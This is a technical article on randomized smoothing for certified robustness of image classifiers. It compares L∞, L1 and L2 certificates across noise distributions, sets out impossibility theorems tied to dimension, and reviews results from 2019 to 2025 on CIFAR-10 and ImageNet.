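An L∞ attacker with budget r can change every one of the d colour values by r, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length r√d. Gaussian noise resists perturbations up to length σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ) in every direction, so its L∞ radius is

R∞ = σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√d.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their peaked spherical noise loses the same factor.

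| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| L∞ radius that follows from an L2 radius of 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| L2 radius needed to certify 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| σ needed to certify 8/255 with ρ = 0.9 | 1.36 | 9.5 |

An ImageNet image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its L∞ radius is one-seventh as large at the same σ and ρ.

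Other simple noises certify smaller L∞ radii than Gaussian noise of the same variance. Suppose the noise coordinates are independent and have a continuous density h. The worst L∞ attack shifts every coordinate, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum of thousands of small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian. The radius is then about Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√(d·I), where I = E[(h′/h)²] is the Fisher information, which measures how easy it is to detect a small shift in one coordinate. For a given variance, the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information, 1/σ². Laplace noise has twice as much, so it certifies 71% of the Gaussian radius. The jumps in the uniform density make I infinite, and the radius shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

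For σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and d = 3,072, the L∞ radii are:

| Noise | L∞ radius |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.9/255 |
| Laplace | 4.2/255 |
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | 0.23/255 |
| Uniform on a cube | 0.15/255 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, noise with spherical level sets also certified more images against L∞ attacks than noise with cubic or cross-polytope level sets.

### A crystal too complex to sample

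The Wulff crystal for L∞ attacks should do at least as well as a sphere when the vote is close. But it is the sum of segments along all the diagonals of a d-dimensional cube, and for CIFAR-10 the cube has about 10^924 diagonals. Yang and colleagues describe the crystal as hard to sample from and connected to many open problems about polytopes.

In high dimensions, a developer loses little by using a sphere instead of the crystal. For a direction n of length 1, the distance from the crystal's centre to the plane that bounds it in that direction is the average of |±n₁ ± n₂ … ± n_d| over all choices of signs. This average ranges from 0.71, halfway between two coordinate axes, to 1, along an axis. If n is spread over many coordinates, the sum is nearly Gaussian and the average is close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Almost all directions in 3,072 dimensions are like this, so the crystal is close to a sphere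 in almost every direction.

Cubes and cross-polytopes do not become nearly optimal in this way. When each shape has volume 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the loss rate against L∞ attacks is about 91 for the ball, 120 for the cross-polytope and 3,072 for the cube.

### Noise with a mixed norm

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on the sphere by combining two norms in one density:

‖z‖∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2λ²)).

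Among noise vectors of the same Euclidean length, the first factor gives more weight to those whose largest coordinate is small, so that all their coordinates are similar in size. The level sets therefore extend further towards the corners of the cube, which is also the direction of the longest L∞ attacks. Zhang and colleagues expected this to increase the overlap between the original and the shifted noise.

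They proved that the worst attack of size r is (r, r, …, r), whatever the value of the multiplier μ in their dual problem. The dual bound is therefore exact, and they could estimate it by sampling, as for their other noises. They also considered using the L∞ norm in both factors, but they proved that this noise is unsuitable for L∞ attacks, and it did worse than spherical noise in a five-dimensional test.

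On CIFAR-10, they compared the mixed-norm noise with Gaussian noise, using networks that earlier researchers had trained with Gaussian noise:

| L∞ radius | Gaussian | Mixed norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 58% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 42% | 47% |
| 6/255 | 31% | 38% |
| 8/255 | 25% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 18% | 23% |
| 12/255 | 13% | 17% |

The mixed-norm noise certified about as many images at 8/255 as Gaussian noise did at 6/255. Such a large gain is surprising, because spheres should be almost optimal for close votes in 3,072 dimensions. The gain could come from confident votes, which the crystal theorem does not cover, or from a higher ρ under the new noise. The published accuracies are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

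On ImageNet, neither noise gave Zhang and colleagues a useful L∞ certificate. They attributed this to the much higher dimension.

### A limit for every smoothing scheme

Yang and colleagues proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable under two conditions. Their theorem allows each input x to have its own distribution q_x of noisy copies, so it covers splitting noise and noise fitted to the input as well as additive noise. The conditions are:

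- **Robustness.** If a class has at least 1/2 + s of the vote at x, it has at least 1/2 at every input within a distance ε of x, whatever the base classifier is.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote for a class differs by at least ℓ between them.

Without the second condition, a developer could achieve any radius by adding so much noise that the smoothed classifier gives nearly the same answer everywhere.

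Both conditions concern the total variation distance between q_x and q_y, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have similar distributions, and accuracy requires distant inputs to have clearly different distributions. A useful smoothing scheme therefore maps the input space into the space of distributions without distorting distances too much. Mathematicians call such a map a low-distortion embedding, and they already had a way to show that some norms don't have one.

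The obstacle is a property called cotype. For a given norm, let C₂ be the smallest constant for which

the average of ‖±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x_n‖ over all signs ≥ (1/C₂)·√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)

holds for every list of vectors. Take d vectors, each of which changes a different colour value by 1. The right-hand square root is √d. In L2, every signed sum also has length √d, so these vectors are compatible with C₂ = 1. In L∞, every signed sum has size 1, so C₂ must be at least √d. Total variation is half the L1 distance between two densities, and L1 spaces have a C₂ that stays bounded in any dimension. An embedding of L∞ into the space of distributions must therefore distort distances by a factor of order √d.

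The theorem states that if s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, then

ε ≤ K·(s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C₂

for another constant K. For Lp attacks this gives

ε = O(min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))).

The dimension-dependent factor is:

| Attack norm | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L4 | 0.134 | 0.051 |
| L∞ | 0.018 | 0.0026 |

The constant K is unspecified, so these numbers are not radii, but they show how fast the limit falls. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d for every p, so any other scheme that meets the two conditions can improve on it only by a constant factor.

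For L1 attacks, the radius need not shrink with dimension, and the uniform certificate 2λ(ρ − 1/2) contains no d. But the radius cannot grow with dimension either under the two conditions. Yang and colleagues cite as supporting evidence that their L1 certificates reached radii of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How strong the accuracy condition is

Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild because any base classifier may be used to tell the two inputs apart. But it also applies to pairs that no useful classifier needs to tell apart, such as two photographs that differ only in one colour value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. These photographs are at distance 1 in both L1 and L∞.

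Suppose a system shrinks an ImageNet image to 32 × 32 by averaging each 7 × 7 block, then adds noise. An L∞ attack of size r changes each average by at most r. The L∞ radius is therefore the same as for a CIFAR-10 image, and seven times larger than if the system had added Gaussian noise with the same σ and ρ to the full image. The L1 radius is 49 times larger, because an L1 attack of size r changes the averages by a total of at most r/49.

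This system violates the accuracy condition, since two images with the same block averages have identical noisy copies even if their details differ. The theorem therefore limits schemes that preserve every detail of the input. If a classifier can recognise objects in small images, shrinking them first can avoid some of the loss, but the classifier gives up any accuracy the missing detail would have provided.

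### What other impossibility proofs assume

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved the same rate, d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, for a large class of noises with independent, identically distributed coordinates. A classifier that uses only the average colour value shows where the rate comes from. If each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√d. An L∞ attack of size r moves the average by the full r. For symmetric noise, Chebyshev's inequality then limits the certified radius to

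R∞ ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9 this limit is 2.24σ/√d, compared with 1.28σ/√d for Gaussian noise, so no symmetric noise with independent coordinates can double the Gaussian radius at this σ and ρ.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the radius and asked how much additive noise is needed to certify it. If a probability lead of γ over the runner-up class is enough to certify radius r for every base classifier, then shifting the noise by up to r can change the probability of any region by at most γ.

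On a line, this means that no interval of length r can contain more than γ of the noise. To see why, cover the line with intervals of that length. The probabilities of two intervals can differ by at most γ, and intervals far from the centre have a probability close to zero. The noise must therefore spread over many intervals. In d dimensions, Blum and colleagues apply this argument along at least d/2 perpendicular directions that point towards corners of a cube, and add up the results with the Pythagorean theorem. They conclude that at least 99% of the coordinates need a noise variance of order

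r²·d^(1 − 2/p)·(1 − γ)/γ².

For L∞ attacks, the noise variance grows in proportion to the dimension d, so when d is large enough the noise overwhelms any single pixel. Yang and colleagues consider this only indirect evidence, because heavy noise does not by itself prove that classification fails. For example, a network can average out noise over neighbouring pixels.

Blum and colleagues also state that noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates must be heavy-tailed when p is above 2. Their inequality does not show that the noise must be heavy-tailed in the usual sense, because it requires a large tail probability at only one distance from zero. Gaussian noise with a large enough σ satisfies the inequality, and they describe Gaussian noise as almost optimal for L∞ certificates.

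Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (*Completing the Picture*, 2021) extended the negative results to L2 attacks for a much larger family of noises symmetric about the origin. They used functional optimization to derive two upper bounds and reported that the radius scales as O(1/√d). For Gaussian noise, which belongs to this family, the L2 radius does not depend on d when σ is fixed. The O(1/√d) rate therefore makes sense only relative to the total length of the noise, about σ√d for the Gaussian.

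| Proof | Noise covered | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any scheme, even if the noise depends on the input | Lp radius of at most order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)) | Inputs at distance 1 remain distinguishable |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identically distributed coordinates | Lp radius shrinks like d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2 | Fixed noise per coordinate |
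| Blum and colleagues | Any additive noise | Variance must grow like d^(1 − 2/p) for p above 2 | Fixed radius and lead, every base classifier |
| Wu and colleagues | A large family symmetric about the origin | L2 radius shrinks like 1/√d | Fixed total length of the noise |

Dimension also restricts methods that choose a different amount of noise for each input. Súkeník (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that σ can change only slowly, in relative terms, from one input to the next. On ImageNet, for example, a 1% increase in σ lengthens a Gaussian noise vector by 3.9σ, while its length normally varies by only 0.7σ. A base classifier could therefore recognise the change from a single noisy copy and return a different label.

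### Certificates that use more than ρ

All these limits assume that the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed ρ. A certificate can avoid them by using more information about the classifier. For L0 attacks, which change a limited number of features, Lee and colleagues used the structure of a decision tree to certify more. For general networks, the moment-based method of Dvijotham and colleagues certifies more, but it is very slow. Yang and colleagues also suggest looking for a scheme that exploits having many classes, since their theorem covers only two. But existing certificates compare only the top two classes, so the limit applies to them too.

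*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds one measurement. The method samples the network's votes under the ordinary noise, then estimates a second probability, B, by sampling them under another distribution, usually the same noise restricted to vectors no longer than some limit T. The certificate then only has to hold for base classifiers that match both ρ and B, so the worst case is less severe.

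The smoothing noise is a Gaussian with a strong central peak, like the noises of Zhang and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, its density is proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−3060)·exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2λ²)). Because 3060 is close to the dimension d, the length of the noise vector varies by about 20%.

B can help if, for example, the base classifier is right whenever the noise is shorter than T = σ√d and wrong whenever it is longer. About 55% of this peaked noise is shorter than T, so ρ is 0.55, which on its own certifies an L2 radius of only about 0.13σ. The certified radius can be larger with B = 1, because every error then lies outside the ball of radius T. In high dimensions, a noise vector is almost perpendicular to the attack, so an attack of length R increases its length from s to about √(s² + R²). The correct label keeps its majority until the attack pushes half the noise beyond T, which happens at R ≈ 0.23σ√d,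 or 13σ on CIFAR-10.

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* proves an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for a range of peaked noises, provided that the network makes no errors on noise vectors shorter than T. Dividing by √d gives an L∞ radius of at least 0.02σ in any sufficiently high dimension, so this guarantee does not shrink as the dimension d grows.

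Real networks do make errors on shorter noise, and even a few errors can greatly reduce the radius. If the classifier in the example is wrong on 1% of the noise inside the ball, those errors could all lie in the direction of the attack, and the radius then falls from 13σ to at most about σ.

The 2024 paper replaced the exponent 2 in the exponential factor with other values of η. In theory, values below 2 should work better for a network without errors inside the ball. On real networks they worked worse, and η = 8 did best. These are the certified L2 accuracies with double sampling, for networks trained on the peaked noise with η = 2:

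| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, peaked, η = 2 | CIFAR-10, peaked, η = 8 | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | ImageNet, peaked, η = 2 | ImageNet, peaked, η = 8 | ImageNet, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| 1.0 | 20.2% | 20.6% | 21.5% | 35.2% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| 2.0 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
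| 3.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

The larger exponent improved the peaked noise by up to 6.4 percentage points, at a radius of 3.25 on ImageNet. Ordinary Gaussian noise did at least as well in every row, even though the networks had trained on peaked noise. The paper concludes that Gaussian noise is probably the upper limit for the peaked family.

Double sampling has also not produced large L∞ certificates in practice. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise with double sampling certified 11.4% of images at the L2 radius of 3 in the table, which corresponds to an L∞ radius of about 2/255. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% at the same radius using ρ alone, though with different networks.

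## How L1 certificates compare with Gaussian L2 certificates

A certified radius of 1 against L2 attacks is a much stronger guarantee than a certified radius of 1 against L1 attacks. Every perturbation δ of d colour values satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d·‖δ‖₂.

The L1 norm of a perturbation is at least its L2 norm and at most √d times its L2 norm, where d is the number of input values. It equals the L2 norm when only one value changes, and √d times the L2 norm when all values change by the same amount. The L1 ball of radius r therefore lies inside the L2 ball of radius r, so an L2 certificate at r is also an L1 certificate at r. An L1 certificate at r, however, guarantees an L2 radius of only r/√d. For example, an L1 radius of 4 implies an L2 radius of 0.072 on CIFAR-10 and 0.010 on 224 × 224 ImageNet images.

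An L1 ball also has far less volume than an L2 ball of the same radius in high dimensions. To match the volume of an L2 ball of radius 1, an L1 ball needs a radius of about 42 in 3,072 dimensions and about 295 in 150,528 dimensions.

### An L1 budget in pixels

The same change to an image can be large in one norm and small in the other:

| Change to the image | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
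| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.73 |
| Four colour values from 0 to 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,020 colour values by 1/255 each | 4 | 0.125 |
| Every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Every value of an ImageNet image by 1/255 | 590 | 1.52 |

An L1 radius of 4 covers the first four changes, but not brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one level, which nobody would notice. An L2 radius of 0.22 covers that change.

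When pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an L2 certificate of radius R > 1 covers more L1 attacks than the general inequality ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ guarantees. No colour value can change by more than 1, so δᵢ² ≤ |δᵢ|, and summing gives ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁. The certificate therefore covers all such attacks up to an L1 norm of R², rather than R. For example, an L2 radius of 2 covers every valid image within an L1 distance of 4.

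### One noise, two norms

Anyone who uses Gaussian noise for L2 gets an L1 guarantee of the same radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ), for free. Any extra L1 robustness from Laplace or uniform noise therefore has to be worth the loss in L2. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the dimension of CIFAR-10, the radii are:

| Noise | L1 radius | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Laplace | 1.14 | At most 0.91 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0.032 |

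Uniform noise certifies an L1 radius 8% larger than the Gaussian one, but its L2 radius is only a fortieth as large. An L2 attacker can spread a perturbation of L2 length r evenly over all d values, which gives it an L1 norm of r√d. Under uniform noise with ρ = 0.9, this attack can tie the vote once its L1 norm reaches about 1.02λ, which here is an L2 length of 0.032. The Laplace figure comes from the same attack and is an upper limit, because another attack might succeed at a smaller L2 length.

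The gain in measured L1 accuracy is much larger than 8%. Yang and colleagues published their Gaussian L1 results only as curves, but we can estimate the gain from Gaussian L2 accuracies, which also hold for L1. At radii of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' uniform-noise networks had L1 accuracies 6, 12, 17 and 23 percentage points higher than the Gaussian L2 accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured.

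The comparison is rough because different people trained the networks. The Gaussian networks also used noise levels σ of at most 1, while the uniform networks used levels up to 3.5, so the gap at a radius of 2 partly reflects the difference in the range of σ.

### Why a higher L1 score can mean less robustness

Papers on smoothing often report L1 results for Laplace noise and L2 results for Gaussian noise in tables with the same radii. The baselines that Zhang and colleagues measured are an example:

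| Benchmark and radius | Laplace noise, L1 attacks | Gaussian noise, L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 62% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 30% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 12% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29% | 19% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 15% | 9% |

The Laplace column is higher in every row, but it covers a much smaller set of attacks. Every L1 attack of size at most r is also an L2 attack of size at most r, so any classifier is at least as accurate against the L1 attacks as against the L2 attacks.

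In the CIFAR-10 row at a radius of 1, the Gaussian classifier resists L1 and L2 attacks of size 1 on 23% of images. The Laplace classifier resists L1 attacks of that size on 30% of images, but its certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.018 on them. On ImageNet at an L1 radius of 2, the L2 guarantee is 0.005, little more than one brightness level in a single colour value. The Laplace classifier may well resist larger L2 attacks, but proving this would require deriving an L2 certificate for its noise.

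In these rows, L1 accuracy is 7 and 10 points higher with Laplace noise than with the Gaussian certificate, but this doesn't show that the Laplace classifier is more robust overall.

### Using the gradient to enlarge Gaussian certificates

A Gaussian certificate gives equal L1 and L2 radii because it uses only ρ. Suppose the base classifier has a flat decision boundary that depends equally on all 3,072 colour values. Changing one value then moves the image towards the boundary by only 1/√3,072 of the change, so the true L1 radius is about 55 times the L2 radius. But ρ doesn't reveal the boundary's direction, so the certificate must also hold for a boundary that depends on only one colour value, for which the two radii are equal.

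*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) recovers some of this information from the gradient of the winner's share of the vote, which is how quickly that share changes as the image moves in each direction. The certificate then only has to hold for base classifiers that match both the measured ρ and gradient.

For L2 attacks this helps when the gradient is short. The usual worst case, a half-space, has the longest gradient possible for its ρ. A shorter gradient rules it out, and the worst base classifier becomes a slab, which returns the winning label only between two parallel walls. If the gradient is zero, the image lies midway between the walls. Solving the equations of Mohapatra and colleagues for this extreme case gives:

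| ρ | L2 radius from ρ alone | L2 radius with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

A long gradient also helps against L1 attacks if it is spread over many colour values. The worst L1 attack still changes a single value, and its radius depends on the gradient's Euclidean length and its largest component. If the largest component is small compared with the length, every single-value attack moves the image almost parallel to the boundary.

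Measuring the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. Estimating the two numbers takes far fewer. To find the length, Mohapatra and colleagues split the noisy copies into two groups, estimate the gradient from each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The sampling errors in the groups are independent, so they cancel on average. The L∞ radius depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and estimating this sum takes a number of noisy copies proportional to d.

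They tested the method on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using 200,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. Certified accuracy rose only marginally against L2 attacks, but significantly against L1 attacks and against L2 attacks restricted to the red channel. These results would fit networks whose decision boundaries are fairly flat near the image and depend on many colour values, although errors in the gradient estimate may also have limited the L2 gain.

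The improved L1 accuracy was still lower than with uniform noise. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that their method is the best choice for defending against several kinds of attack at once, because uniform noise does poorly against L2 attacks. The radii in the two norms support this.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also adds the gradient to a Gaussian certificate and finds "relatively modest improvements". Its bounds are tight, so no proof could give a larger certificate from the same two measurements. The paper calls this a meaningful negative result for research on certificates that use still more derivatives.

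### Gaussian L2 results in 2025

The Gaussian baselines above date from 2019, and L2 accuracy has risen a great deal since then with the same noise and radius formula. Most of the gain comes from denoised smoothing with diffusion models, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* improved on this by adjusting the random noise for each training image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, then training the classifier on the result.

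| Benchmark and L2 radius | Gaussian noise, 2019 | Diffusion denoising with a fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | With adjusted noise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The ImageNet figures for 2025 come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of about five percentage points. Denoising is not clearly better at small radii. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier reached 63.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

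*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* replaces the denoiser and the classifier with one network. It reports ImageNet accuracies 5.3% higher on average than the 2022 method, with 85 times less computation. The saving matters because some diffusion methods are slow, including one that needed 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses σ separately for each image without the memory that earlier methods needed. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to label the image and certify a radius for the label. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, because every image within it gets the same σ. The argument doesn't require Gaussian noise, so it would also work with uniform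 noise and L1 attacks.

On ImageNet, ordinary denoised smoothing with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images than the dual system at every tabulated radius up to 1.5. At a radius of 1, it certified 52.4%, compared with 48.0% for the dual system and 41.0% for the best earlier method that adapts σ to the image. The dual system did better only at a radius of 2, where it certified 17.0%. The fixed σ cannot certify that radius, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 noisy copies is 1.6.

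The newer Gaussian results also change the L1 comparison on ImageNet:

| L1 radius | Uniform noise, stability training, 2020 | Gaussian noise, adjusted-noise training, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 48% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 43% | 29% |

Up to a radius of 1.5, the Gaussian system certifies more images against L1 attacks than the uniform one, even though it was built for L2. For attacks within the pixel range, its 40% at an L2 radius of 2 also holds at an L1 radius of 4, where uniform noise reached 39%. (The uniform figure would rise slightly under the same restriction.)

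This is not evidence that Gaussian noise is better for L1, because the newer system combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a large pretrained classifier, while the older one is a single ResNet-50. A similarly powerful system trained for uniform noise might well put uniform noise ahead again. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 system's 46.6% at a radius of 1 is still well below the 59% for uniform noise and 63% for splitting noise.

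### Choosing a norm

The right norm depends on what limits the attacker. An L1 limit fits when the total amount of change is limited, however the attacker distributes it. For instance, a fraudster might be able to falsify a financial record by a limited total amount, in one entry or across many. In images, an L1 limit describes large changes to a few colour values, possibly combined with slight changes elsewhere. If the attacker can alter a fixed number of values by any amount, an L0 certificate matches the threat more directly.

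An L2 limit allows a much larger total change than an L1 limit of the same size if the attacker spreads the change thinly, so it suits attacks that add a faint pattern across the whole image. An L∞ limit restricts each colour value separately and is the usual way to model changes too small to see anywhere in the image. A developer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect is safer with a Gaussian L2 certificate, because it also covers L1 attacks of the same size and L∞ attacks up to 1/√d of that size.

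Another advantage of L1 guarantees is that splitting noise can make them deterministic. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks whose structure limits how fast their output can change, objects that randomized smoothing can certify an image wrongly and needs thousands of network runs per image. It considers even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security is critical. Splitting noise avoids these errors and needs fewer runs. A developer who needs a deterministic L2 guarantee at ImageNet scale still has to build it into the network.
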